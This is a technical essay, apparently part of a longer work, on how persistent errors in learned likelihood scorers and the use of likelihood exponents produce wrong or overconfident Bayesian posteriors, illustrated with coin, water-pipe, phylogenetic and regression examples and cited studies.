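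Even when the reused estimate is quite accurate, it can cause a large error in the likelihood. In *When (not) to trust Monte Carlo approximations for hierarchical Bayesian inference*, Heinzel and Vitale (2025) give the example of a likelihood that divides by the same integral 100 times. The integral's true value is 1, and an estimate from 1,000 random draws is typically off by 1.8%. By their formula, dividing by this estimate 100 times gives a result about 5.4 times too large on average. They also found cases in which the posterior was unreliable even though every integral passed its own accuracy check.

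Reusing samples across observations can make a fresh error persistent. In the standard method, each merger has its own samples, so the errors on different mergers are unrelated. *Gravitational-wave hierarchical inference from population samples* (2026) instead draws samples from the candidate population, so one set can serve several mergers. The variance then has extra terms linking the mergers, which are no longer negligible in general.

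The measured exponents of 0.7 and 1.6 are below the formula's 1 and 2 because similar candidate populations share part of the error. *Precision Requirements for Monte Carlo Sums within Hierarchical Bayesian Inference* (2022) shows that the variance of the difference between two nearby candidates shrinks with the square of the distance between them. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, the candidates that are still plausible lie closer together, and more of their error cancels. In the best case, this removes one power of n from each term.

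This cancellation is unreliable for a learned posterior over distinct explanations, such as a cracked pipe and an old filter, because they don't become more alike as samples come in. When explanations lie on a continuous scale, the errors still don't cancel enough to compare close candidates reliably, because halving the distance between two candidates halves the typical error but cuts the true gap to a quarter.

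### Scores that don't sum to one

The previous section's coin results assumed a normalised scorer, one whose probabilities sum to one under each explanation. With raw scores, the exponentials can sum to a different total for each explanation, and every observation adds the logarithm of that total to the explanation's score as an offset.

Suppose a scorer is exact about the coin's explanation A but assigns 0.525 to both heads and tails under B. It correctly treats the two sides as equally likely under B, but the scores sum to 1.05. Each toss therefore gives B an extra 0.049 nats, more than twice the true gap of 0.020 nats in A's favor. B gains a net 0.029 nats per toss, and after 1,000 tosses the typical odds are about three trillion to one for B. An excess of just over 2% would cancel all the evidence for A.

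A developer could fix this for a coin by dividing by 1.05, but for photographs or documents the sum runs over more possible observations than any computer can list.

Training doesn't determine the offset when a network learns only to identify which explanation produced a given observation. Adding the same amount to the scores of all explanations for that observation doesn't change the training loss. *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (2022) analyses such an offset in NRE-B, an existing training method. The offset can make a scorer fail a check on its likelihoods, but it doesn't change the posterior because it is the same for every explanation.

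In the reverse task, the network is given one explanation and picks the observation it produced. The network can then add any constant to all of that explanation's scores, again without changing its loss. This constant doesn't cancel, and over n observations it adds up to n times its size. The same risk arises if a developer asks a language model to rate from 0 to 100 how well an observation fits an explanation and treats the rating as a log-likelihood.

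Normalisation removes the offset but not every persistent error: the scorer with the 0.72 is normalised too.

### The logarithm of a noisy average

Many explanations leave some details open. If the pipe has cracked, the chance of a cloudy sample may depend on where the crack is and how high the water pressure was that morning. The likelihood of the sample is an average over these hidden causes, weighted by their probabilities. A scorer usually can't compute the whole average, so it makes a Monte Carlo estimate by drawing some hidden causes at random, scoring the sample under each one and averaging the results.

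The estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm is not. Suppose it is 20% too high half of the time and 20% too low the other half. The logarithm of 1.2 is +0.182 and the logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223, so the log-likelihood comes out 0.020 nats too low on average. Heinzel and Vitale give a general approximation for what happens when a curved function acts on a Monte Carlo estimate. Putting the logarithm into their formula gives

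$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat p\big]\approx\log p-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}$$

The score is too low by half the relative variance of the estimate. In this example the relative variance is 0.04, so the score is too low by 0.02, which happens to equal the true score gap between the 0.60 and 0.50 coins. If A has hidden causes and B has none, this bias alone cancels all the evidence for A. If both have hidden causes and their estimates are equally noisy, the two biases cancel. The bias therefore penalizes whichever explanation has the noisier estimates, often the one that leaves more unspecified.

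If the scorer draws new hidden causes for each observation, the random errors in its likelihood estimates are independent across observations. The bias they cause still accumulates, because an underestimate lowers the log-likelihood more than an equal overestimate raises it. More draws reduce the bias, but the number needed per observation rises with the number of observations. If a single draw has a relative variance of 1, keeping the total bias below 0.1 nats over 10,000 observations takes 50,000 draws per observation.

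*Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020) studies a related problem in cognitive science, using models that can simulate a person's response in an experiment but whose probability for that response can't be calculated directly. The obvious way to estimate the probability is to run the simulation a fixed number of times and count how often it reproduces the real response. If it never does, the estimate is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Researchers can avoid this by adding one to both the number of matches and the number of runs.

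Van Opheusden and colleagues show that every estimator of the log probability that uses a fixed number of simulation runs is biased. They point out that the total bias grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. The bias can be large even on one trial. If the true probability of a response is 1/200 and the simulation runs 100 times, the add-one estimate of the log probability is too high by about one nat on average. This error favors the explanation that predicted the response worst. They warn that such biases can reverse a comparison between models.

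Their alternative, inverse binomial sampling, keeps running the simulation until it reproduces the response. If this takes K runs, the estimate of the log-probability is

$$-\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

The estimate is 0 if the simulator first matches the observation on the first run, and −1.83 if it first matches on the fourth. These estimates average to the true log-probability, so the only remaining error is random noise, drawn independently for each observation. For rare responses, the variance of this noise approaches 1.64 per observation. Over 1,000 observations, the standard deviation could reach 41 nats, which researchers have to reduce by repeating the procedure and averaging. The method also needs a simulator with a fair chance of reproducing each observation exactly, which rules out photographs and long texts.

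### Text scored one token at a time

A language model assigns a log-probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and these add up to the log-likelihood of the text. The errors on the tokens add up too, so the same bias can enter the total up to 500 times in a 500-token document.

Suppose the water company files a 500-token report on each sample, and only the word "cloudy" or "clear" helps distinguish between the cracked pipe and the filter. That word favors the pipe by an average of 0.19 nats. Suppose also that the filter explanation sounds more like a technical report, so putting it first raises the model's probability for every token in the report by 0.1%. This adds 0.5 nats per report in favor of the filter. After 100 reports, the bias toward the filter is 50 nats, while the evidence for the pipe averages 19 nats.

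Averaging over the tokens instead of summing wouldn't change this, because it divides both the evidence and the bias by 500. Testing the model's next-word predictions wouldn't help much either, since an error of 0.1% is far too small to stand out.

### When calibration makes the product valid

Developers often judge a scorer by its calibration, and in one strict form calibration does protect the posterior. Take observations that come from A half of the time and from B the other half, and let the scorer give each one a probability r that it came from A. The scorer is calibrated for this pair if, among all observations that receive a given r, a fraction r really did come from A. Because the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule gives

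$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{P(\text{score }r\mid A)}{P(\text{score }r\mid B)}$$

The scorer's odds are therefore the true likelihood ratio for the score, though they may not be the ratio for the full observation, because the score may omit relevant information. If the observations are independent given the explanation, so are their scores, and the product of the odds is the true likelihood ratio for the series of scores. The drift is then a KL divergence between two distributions of scores, so the odds can't favor the wrong explanation in the long run.

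Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, built a method for particle physics on this fact. They train a classifier to distinguish data simulated under two hypotheses. They then run more simulations under each hypothesis, record how often each classifier output occurs, and use the ratio of those frequencies in place of the raw output. If the output always rises with the true likelihood ratio, this recovers the true ratio exactly. Otherwise, the analysis loses statistical power, but its conclusions remain valid.

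Random observation errors can slow a scorer down without leading it to the wrong answer. Suppose a camera misreads 20% of coin tosses at random, so it reports heads 56% of the time under A and 50% under B. A scorer calibrated on these reports gains 0.007 nats per toss for A instead of 0.020. It needs about 2.8 times as many tosses, but it still settles on A. The scorer that uses 0.72 receives every toss correctly, yet becomes certain of B.

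Forensic scientists use the same idea when they compare voice recordings. A speaker-recognition system reports a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how much more likely two recordings are if one person made both than if two people did. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, define calibration by the rule that "the LR of the LR is the LR". In a calibrated system, a reported ratio of ten is ten times as common for pairs of recordings from one person as for pairs from two people.

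A calibrated ratio for a hypothesis averages exactly 1 when the other hypothesis is true, and this has to hold in both directions. On tosses from B, the coin scorer multiplies the odds for A by 1.44 or 0.56 equally often, which averages 1. On tosses from A, its factors for B are 0.69 and 1.79, which average 1.13, so a check on data from B alone would have missed the problem.

The rule also limits how often a calibrated scorer can be confidently wrong. When A is true, the product of the ratios for B averages 1, so it can reach 99 in at most one dataset out of 99, however many observations there are. After 1,000 tosses, the coin scorer gives B odds above 99 to 1 in 73% of datasets.

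That scorer doesn't look badly calibrated on single tosses:

| Toss | How often | Scorer's probability of A | Correct probability of A | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 55% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 4.5 |
| Tails | 45% | 35.9% | 44.4% | 8.5 |

The average error, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 6.3 percentage points. When the explanations are more similar, a smaller error is enough to make the scorer prefer the wrong one. The scorer in the previous section gives the 0.60 coin a probability of 0.62 and ends up preferring a rival of 0.59, with a calibration error of about one percentage point on a single toss. A developer needs about 300 tosses of known origin to detect the larger error at two standard errors from the tails alone, and about 15,000 to detect the smaller one.

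All this assumes that the observations are independent given the explanation. When they overlap, each score must be calibrated given everything before it, rather than separately. In *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Song, Li and Liu (2026) predict whether a language model's final answer will be correct by adding up calibrated log-likelihood ratios as the model reasons. Each ratio comes from all or part of the text so far, so successive ratios largely reuse the same evidence. Song and colleagues call their belief-tracking model misspecified for this reason.

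The simplest version still gave better probabilities than a moving average in all nine listed settings, though it ranked answers better than the best standard baseline in only one. It may hold up partly because the model lets the reasoning switch between a reliable and an unreliable state. This pulls the accumulated odds back toward the middle at each step and keeps them bounded, whereas the odds in a posterior over fixed explanations can grow without limit.

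### Why calibration across many pairs is not enough

Developers usually pool the scorer's judgments on many pairs of explanations, rather than checking each pair separately, and test whether explanations given a 60% probability are right 60% of the time. A scorer can pass this test perfectly even if its probabilities are wrong for every pair, because overestimates on some pairs can cancel underestimates on others.

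Suppose half of the cases compare coins with heads probabilities of 0.75 and 0.55, and the other half compare coins with heads probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. Each coin in a pair is equally likely to be the real one. In both pairs, the scorer gives the coin with the higher heads probability a 60% chance of being the real one after heads and a 40% chance after tails.

| Cases | Correct probability of the higher coin after heads | After tails | Nats per toss for the higher coin when it is the real one | When it is not |
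|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or 0.55 | 57.7% | 35.7% | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| 0.45 or 0.25 | 64.3% | 42.3% | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Both together | 60% | 40% | | |

The bottom row matches the scorer exactly, so its pooled calibration error is zero. The error averages about three percentage points within each pair, but in opposite directions for the two pairs. The scorer's posterior always converges on the 0.75 coin in the first pair and the 0.25 coin in the second, whichever coin is real. If the real coin is the 0.55 one, 100 tosses typically produce odds of 58 to 1 against it, whereas an exact scorer would give about 12,000 to 1 for it. The biases cancel in the pool because it combines both pairs, but they accumulate in a posterior because it multiplies likelihoods from a single pair.

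Researchers who infer the parameters of simulations often check coverage, which pools results over many generated test cases to see whether the regions that should contain the true parameter 90% of the time do. Falkiewicz et al. (2023) note in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* that an accurate posterior must pass this check, but an inaccurate one can too. For example, a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes.

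Calibrating every pair among a thousand explanations would take 499,500 checks. Calibrating each explanation against one common reference would take only a thousand, but this can fail. Let the reference be a fair coin, the right explanation A a coin that lands heads with probability 0.60, and the rival B a coin that does so with probability 0.65. Suppose the scorer compares B with the reference exactly but can't distinguish A from the reference, so it always gives each of those two 50%. Both comparisons are perfectly calibrated. But on tosses from A, B gains an average of 0.015 nats per toss over the reference, while A gains nothing. After 1,000 tosses, the typical odds are about 2.5 million to one for B over A.

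Cranmer and colleagues train a single classifier that takes the two hypotheses as inputs, so they don't need to train a new one for each pair. They caution that it isn't clear whether the classifier will be optimal for pairs that weren't combined in training, so they calibrate its output with new simulations for the hypotheses they are considering. This is practical when a simulator can generate data under any hypothesis. For an explanation written in ordinary language, such as a crack in a town's water pipe, there is often no simulator, and the scorer may be the only source of probabilities.

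## False confidence when no explanation is scored correctly

A scorer can be wrong about every explanation, including the right one. If two explanations, as scored, predict the data about equally badly, the drift between them is close to zero and the observations favor neither. In most such cases the posterior still goes to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, and chance determines which. Ideally it would stay near 50% however much data came in.

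### A fair coin and two biased candidates

The main example in Yang and Zhu is a fair coin that the analyst believes lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, with a prior of one half on each. The same situation could arise in a learned posterior if explanation A is that the coin is fair, explanation B is that it lands heads with probability 0.6, and the scorer is exact about B but scores A as if its heads probability were 0.4. The scorer's error then exactly cancels A's true advantage of 0.020 nats per toss.

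Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, at 0.405 nats per surplus head. A surplus of 12 is enough to push the posterior above 99%, whether the coin has landed a hundred times or a million. But the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so moderate posteriors become rare:

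| Tosses | Typical surplus of heads or tails (one standard deviation) | Standard deviation of the log odds (nats) | Share of datasets with a posterior between 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 41 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 316 | 128 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 405 | 0.9% |

The last column gives Yang and Zhu's exact figures. The remaining datasets split evenly between near certainty of 0.4 and near certainty of 0.6.

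The log odds here follow a random walk, a running total of steps that are equally likely to go up or down. By the arcsine law, in about half of all long runs, the same candidate leads throughout the second half. An analyst who sees one candidate stay ahead while her dataset doubles in size could easily take that as confirmation.

Suppose 1,000 tosses give 520 heads, a surplus of 40 heads over tails. The odds for 0.6 over 0.4 are then about 11 million to one, which would be the correct conclusion if one of the two candidates had to be true. But 520 heads is five standard deviations below the number expected from a 0.6 coin and nearly eight above the number expected from a 0.4 coin. The posterior only compares the candidates with each other, so it doesn't show that both fit very poorly.

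Yang and Zhu mention the view that this is "user error", because the analyst left the true model off the list. They add that analysts can check a model's general fit separately by comparing the data with its predictions. Adding a fair candidate to the list would solve the problem for this coin, but it wouldn't help in the learned version, where the fair coin is already on the list and the scorer assigns it the wrong likelihood.

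### Good, bad and ugly behavior

In *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (2018), Yang and Zhu worked out what happens in general when two models are equally right or equally wrong and the dataset keeps growing. They found three kinds of behavior, which they call good, bad and ugly. Which one occurs depends on whether the two models still make different predictions once each is fitted to the data as well as possible.

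| Behavior | When it happens | What the posterior does in large datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The models are identical, or they overlap and the best fit lies in the overlap | Settles on one moderate value |
| Bad | The models differ, but their best fits make the same predictions | Varies from dataset to dataset across the whole range from 0 to 1 |
| Ugly | The best fits make different predictions and are equally wrong | Goes to 0 in half of the datasets and to 1 in the other half |

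In the good case, suppose one model allows any heads probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and another allows any from 0 to 1. If the coin is fair, the posterior probability of the narrower model converges to 5/6, because its prior density at 0.5 is five times as high.

The bad case is a balance with no bias. Under one model, it reads low by some unknown amount, and under the other, it reads high. As readings accumulate, both models fit a bias close to zero and become indistinguishable, but the posterior probability of "reads low" behaves like a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. One model or the other gets a posterior above 99% in 2% of datasets. If both models assume the readings are three times as precise as they are, Yang and Zhu's formula gives about 44%. More readings don't change the 2% or the 44%. Yang and Zhu consider this relatively harmless in theory, since anyone who looks at the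 fitted bias will see that the two models agree.

The false confidence in the fair-coin example can also occur when the models adjust to the data. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, both models estimate the average of some measurements correctly, but one assumes a variance of 4 and the other a variance of 0.39, when the truth is 1. These two errors lower the expected log likelihood equally, so the posterior becomes certain of one model or the other at random. When Yang and Zhu reduce the larger variance to 3.3, that model becomes the better one, and the posterior eventually settles on it. With 100 measurements, though, the worse model still gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in 5% of datasets. A scorer could cause the same problem by being too vague under one explanation and too precise under the other, even if its average prediction is right under both.

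How a posterior should treat equally wrong models is partly a philosophical question. Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proposes two standards. The stricter one requires the probability of each model to approach one half. The weaker one only requires that strong support for either model, such as a posterior above 0.9, become rarer as data accumulate. He tests both on a fair coin, with one model that covers every bias toward heads and another that covers every bias toward tails. The posterior fails even the weaker standard, because each model gets more than 0.9 in a tenth of datasets, however large. If the models leave out a range of values around 0.5, one of them always ends up with strong support.

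Autzen also suggests a way to avoid the first version of the problem. The two models together include heads probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.5, so a posterior over the heads probability itself concentrates at 0.5 and shows that the coin is fair. A 2024 blog post titled *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* notes that statisticians are usually comfortable with Bayesian inference for continuous quantities, even though a list of separate models can be embedded in a continuous space. A continuous posterior works for a coin because its bias can take any value, but there is no obvious scale connecting explanations such as a cracked pipe and an old filter.

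### Evolutionary trees

The work on coins came out of a practical problem in biology. Biologists use DNA and protein sequences to infer phylogenetic trees, which show how species descended from common ancestors. Each candidate tree is an explanation, and each position in the sequences, or site, is an observation. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave a reasonable tree for five species of great apes a posterior probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites. Biologists have since analyzed thousands of datasets this way, and most groupings have a posterior probability of 100%, so they commonly report only the exceptions.

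Some of these probabilities must be wrong. Yang and Zhu note that the same data can strongly support conflicting trees, depending on the assumed model of evolution, the species included, and whether the analysis uses DNA or the proteins it encodes. Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, compared posteriors with the bootstrap, which redraws the sites at random many times and counts how often a grouping reappears. On real proteins, the posterior reached 100% for groupings that reappeared only about 80% of the time. Modest changes in the data could therefore undo groupings with a posterior probability of 100%. This doesn't prove that the posterior was too high, because biologists still disagree about how to interpret bootstrap percentages.

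The clearest test uses simulated data from a star tree, in which several species split from one ancestor at the same moment. Biologists then compare the three trees that wrongly make some of the species closer relatives than others. The data contain no evidence for any of the three, so most biologists would like each to get a third of the probability. But one of them sometimes gets strong support, a result known as the star-tree paradox.

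Earlier studies had examined the star tree with a correct model of evolution, where the behavior is only "bad". Yang and Zhu looked at a more realistic case with four species, in which the analysis assumes that every site evolves at the same rate when the rates actually vary. The star tree has no internal branch, but because of the wrong assumption, each of the three trees fits best with an internal branch length of 0.010 changes per site instead of zero. The three trees therefore remain distinct, and the behavior becomes "ugly". One tree gets nearly 100% of the posterior probability, and each of the three is equally likely to be the tree that gets it.

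They then simulated a case in which one tree was right, with a short internal branch of 0.002 changes per site. The analysis again ignored the variation in rates, so all three trees fitted imperfectly, though the true one fitted best. With 10,000 sites, a wrong tree got more than 99% of the posterior probability in 16.6% of datasets, and the true tree got less than 1% in 25.0%. With 100,000 sites, these figures were still 9.7% and 10.2%. With a million, neither error occurred in a thousand simulated datasets. Ten years earlier, *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution*, which opened a journal issue on the subject, had described this pattern, in which the method's confidence "increases faster than its accuracy".

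Another possible explanation for the high probabilities is that neighboring sites depend on each other, in which case multiplying their likelihoods counts the same evidence more than once. Yang and Zhu reply that dependence should make the problem worse in protein-coding genes, where sites are more likely to interact, but the more extreme probabilities come from noncoding DNA. This is evidence against dependence as the main cause, though it may still contribute.

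### What makes the random walk take large steps

False confidence appears sooner when single observations move the log odds a lot. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich and his co-authors derived how much the log odds between two regression models vary across datasets. They found that overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the data in very different ways, when they are very flexible and share few parameters, or when they underestimate how variable the data are.

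A simple case shows how the first and last conditions work. Suppose two explanations predict different average readings, m_A and m_B, on a water-clarity meter. The scorer assumes that readings vary with a standard deviation of s, when the real figure is σ. If the real average is halfway between the predictions, the drift is zero and each reading changes the log odds with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{|m_A-m_B|\,\sigma}{s^2}$$

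Suppose the predictions are 0.2 apart and σ is 1. If the scorer correctly assumes that s is 1, each reading moves the log odds by about 0.2 nats, and after 1,000 readings one explanation has more than 99% of the posterior probability in 47% of datasets. If the scorer assumes that s is 0.5, each reading moves the log odds by about 0.8 nats, and this happens in 86% of datasets. Overstating the meter's precision favors neither explanation, but it makes the posterior much more likely to concentrate on one of them.

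The second condition is harder to translate to a learned posterior. The nearest equivalent is probably two long explanations that share few statements, because the scorer can then make many separate errors on each explanation.

Oelrich and his co-authors also document overconfidence in two prominent applications, one in economics and one in neuroscience. They note that the posterior often concentrates on a single model even when no model does much better on other measures of fit or forecasting ability, and that a moderate change in the data can easily shift it to another.

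### When there is always another bad explanation

With a finite list of candidates, the posterior eventually concentrates on the best-scoring one, unless there is a tie. With an infinite list, it may never concentrate on a good candidate, even though the list contains one that would outscore any single rival in the long run.

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved this in 2004 for classifiers, which are rules that sort examples into two classes. A rule doesn't have a likelihood, so analysts commonly give it one by assuming that it errs at some fixed rate, equally often on every kind of example. Grünwald and Langford built a problem in which that assumption is false. Numbers of the kind their theorem allows show how the proof works:

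- One good rule is wrong on 20% of examples. An infinite list of bad rules is wrong on 30%, because each bad rule guesses at random on the 60% of examples that are hard and is right on the rest.
- In a sample of 100, about 60 examples are hard. The chance that a given bad rule guesses all of them correctly is one in 2⁶⁰, but somewhere among the first few times 2⁶⁰ rules, one almost certainly does.
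- Suppose the prior falls off slowly, roughly in proportion to one over a rule's place in the list. The lucky rule then pays about 42 nats for being so far down.
- The good rule is near the top of the list, but its 20 errors cost it about 50 nats of likelihood. The lucky rule leads by roughly 8 nats.

Both penalties grow in proportion to the sample size, so the lead grows too. New examples soon reveal the lucky rule's errors, but by then another rule, even farther down the list, makes no errors on the larger sample.

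When the best rule errs on 20% of examples, the Bayesian classifier can keep erring on almost 36% however much data it gets. When the best rule errs on 1%, the classifier can keep erring on about 4%, though Grünwald and Langford also prove that its average error rate over a long run can't exceed about 8%. A simple alternative method with the same prior does find the good rule, so the data aren't the cause of the failure. Grünwald and Langford caution that the result covers only some ways of applying Bayesian inference to classifiers.

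Their construction is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary regression, where the task is to fit a curve to points. In their simplest experiment, the right curve is a flat line at zero. Half of the points lie exactly at the origin, and the rest scatter around the line. The model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, and the candidate curves are polynomials up to degree 50. With 100 points, the posterior favors wiggly curves that predict badly, although the flat line is the candidate closest to the truth. In the 2017 journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen describe the posterior as moving to "worse and worse models of ever higher dimension".

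In the main experiments, which use up to 50 or 100 input variables instead of powers of one variable, the posterior does recover at very large sample sizes. It needs more data to recover with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise assumption is correct, the extra variables make practically no difference.

The failure comes from averaging the wiggly curves, which all pass close to the origin and spread out elsewhere. Their average therefore makes precise predictions at the origin and vague ones elsewhere, which matches the data better than any single curve with constant noise can. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. The averaged posterior does well on the log-probability it gives to new points, but its squared errors and the individual curves are poor. A developer who tracked only that log-probability would see nothing wrong, while a sampler trained on the same posterior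 would keep producing bad explanations.

These results don't contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem, because it requires conditions that don't hold here, including a limit on the complexity of the set of candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their data "evilly", and they call for further study of whether such failures occur in real data. Their proposed remedy, SafeBayes, reduces the weight of the likelihood relative to the prior.

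### Does the best predictor win in the end?

The usual defense of Bayesian inference with wrong models is that, given enough data, the candidate closest to the truth gets nearly all the posterior probability. Autzen accepts this for a short list of models at unequal distances from the truth, and exact ties are rare. But near ties are common, and they can greatly increase the amount of data needed. The first row of the next table is Yang and Zhu's comparison of 0.42 with 0.60 for a fair coin. The other rows repeat the calculation with the better candidate moved closer to a tie.

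| Heads probability of the better candidate | Share of datasets in which 0.60 gets more than 99% after 1,000 tosses | Tosses until that share falls below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 14.8% | 11,611 |
| 0.41 | 23% | about 49,000 |
| 0.405 | 30% | about 200,000 |
| 0.40 (a tie) | 36% | never |

Halving the distance to the tie makes the wait about four times as long. The posterior alone is not enough to determine the wait, because the posterior depends only on the scored probabilities and the observed tosses, while the wait also depends on the true heads probability.

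The defense is much stronger when the goal is to predict more of the same data. The Bayesian average gives any dataset at least the best candidate's probability multiplied by that candidate's prior. With two candidates and equal priors, its total loss can exceed the better candidate's by at most 0.69 nats, however many tosses there are. Being certain of 0.60 when 0.42 is better adds only 0.0074 nats per toss to the loss, which hardly matters to someone who only wants to forecast the next toss. But the guarantee is only relative to the candidates as scored, and a forecaster who knew that the coin was fair would beat both of them. It also covers only log-probability, and in the regression experiments good log-probabilities went together with poor squared errors.

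As with a constant bias, good forecasts don't help someone who wants to know which explanation is true. The hypotheses that a coin favors heads and that it favors tails can predict a fair coin's flips about equally well, even though they contradict each other. Biologists want to know the tree itself, and with 10,000 sites they can end up nearly certain of the wrong one.

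## What the exponent and a large hypothesis space add

A scorer's persistent errors grow with the number of observations. They can also grow without new data when developers raise the weights to a power β above 1 or let the system search a very large set of explanations. Both are common, and developers usually have sensible reasons for them.

### What β does to the log odds

Raising every weight to the power β multiplies its logarithm by β. The log odds between A and B become

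$$\log\frac{Q_\beta(A)}{Q_\beta(B)}=\beta\left[\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+n\,(D-b)+\text{noise}\right]$$

where the noise is the chance variation of the data around their average. The exponent multiplies the true gap, the bias and the noise alike, so it can't change the sign of the total. With even priors, whichever explanation leads at β = 1 also leads at β = 10, but by ten times as many nats.

The next table returns to the coin with a true heads probability of 0.60, which the scorer treats as 0.72. It compares an exponent of 10 with ten times as many tosses.

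| | Mean log odds for B (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) | Chance that B leads | B gets more than 99% | A gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tosses, β = 1 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.62 | 24% | 9% |
| 100 tosses, β = 10 | 13 | 46 | 0.62 | 54% | 38% |
| 1,000 tosses, β = 1 | 13 | 15 | 0.81 | 73% | 12% |

Increasing the tosses from 100 to 1,000 and setting β = 10 both raise the mean to 13 nats. The extra tosses increase the standard deviation only about threefold, so the mean grows relative to the noise and the bias determines the result in most datasets. The exponent increases the standard deviation tenfold, so chance matters as much as before, and the posterior is as confident as it would be after 1,000 tosses but only as reliable as after 100.

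This affects accurate scorers too. With an exact scorer and 100 tosses, the fair-coin explanation B gets more than 99% of the posterior in fewer than 0.1% of datasets. At β = 10, it does so in about 9%.

An exponent above 1 is correct when the scorer overestimates the noise in its observations. If it uses a standard deviation of 2 for a meter's readings when the true value is 1, β = 4 weights each reading correctly. Something similar may happen in neural networks. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) describes experiments in which Bayesian networks with a raised exponent beat ordinary training, while the same networks at β = 1 could do worse than ordinary training. But those experiments measured how good the predictions were, which is weak evidence about which explanation is true. For a scorer with persistent errors, an exponent below 1 is usually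 safer.

### Raising the likelihood or the whole weight

The formula above applies β to both the prior and the likelihood, but many systems apply β only to the likelihood. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) calls the posterior "cold" in the first case and "tempered" in the second.

The difference is large in the cloudy-water example, where the three samples favor the cracked pipe by 0.83 nats and the prior favors the old filter by 0.69. Applying β = 10 to the whole weight raises the probability of the cracked pipe from 53% to 79%. Applying it to the likelihood alone raises the probability to 99.95%, because the evidence then counts ten times as much relative to the prior.

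An exponent on the likelihood can also change which explanation leads. If the engineer had given the old filter a prior of 3/4, it would lead with 57% at β = 1, but the cracked pipe would lead with 99.9% at β = 10. At β = 10, the evidence needed to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 is only what Bayes' rule would require to overcome a prior of 2 to 1. In the coin example, B took about 530 tosses on average to overtake A when the prior favored A by 1,000 to 1. With β = 10, it would take about 53.

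The two exponents are interchangeable in one common case, where the explanations are settings of a neural network's weights and the prior on each weight is a bell curve. Raising that prior to a power only changes the curve's width. Explanations written in words have no such width, so a developer has to decide what the exponent covers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which concerns language models with imperfect rewards, gives the reference model and the reward separate exponents. It allows the reward's exponent to be zero or negative in case the reward is badly wrong.

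### Why developers raise β

Even a sampler that matches its target distribution exactly can draw poor candidates nearly all the time if they far outnumber the good ones. Suppose one molecule has a reward 100 times as high as each of a million mediocre ones. A GFlowNet that samples in proportion to reward will produce it about once in 10,000 draws. Squaring the rewards raises its share to 1%, cubing them to 50%, and taking the fourth power to 99%.

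Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* for proteins and other objects built piece by piece, where the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. They tried exponents from 4 to 256 in their main experiments. They also developed a sampler that concentrates more sharply than a GFlowNet. On a fluorescent-protein task, its best candidates had an average reward of 2.95, compared with 1.90 for the GFlowNet. The rewards came from a network trained to predict fluorescence, so the comparison doesn't show whether the real proteins would glow more brightly. Jiralerspong and colleagues distinguish this proxy from a hidden true reward.

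Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks*, compared exponents of up to 20 on three RNA design tasks. An exponent of 20 worked best on two, and on the first task an exponent of 1 was clearly worse than the rest. On the third and hardest task, 20 gave a higher average reward but was unstable, and 10 did best overall. They warn that a large exponent turns middling rewards into low ones and can make the sampler lose diversity. With an exponent of 20, a candidate with half the maximum reward has about a millionth of the maximum weight.

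Errors in the reward grow in the same way. A reward that is 1% too high becomes 22% too high at β = 20. If the reward is a likelihood over 100 observations and the scorer overrates one explanation by 0.01 nats on each, that explanation's weight relative to the others is too high by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 20.

Whether this matters depends on how people use the samples. A chemist who tests each candidate in a laboratory wastes some time on the overrated ones, but the tests reveal the errors. When the goal is a posterior, the probabilities are the final result, so no later test catches errors in them.

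Reinforcement learning for language models leads to the same mathematics. Developers train a model to earn a high reward R, usually with a penalty for straying from a reference model. If training succeeds perfectly, the model produces each output y with probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\;e^{R(y)/T}$$

where the temperature T is the strength of the penalty. The reference model plays the part of the prior. If the reward is a log-likelihood, T = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and lower temperatures put an exponent of 1/T on the likelihood alone.

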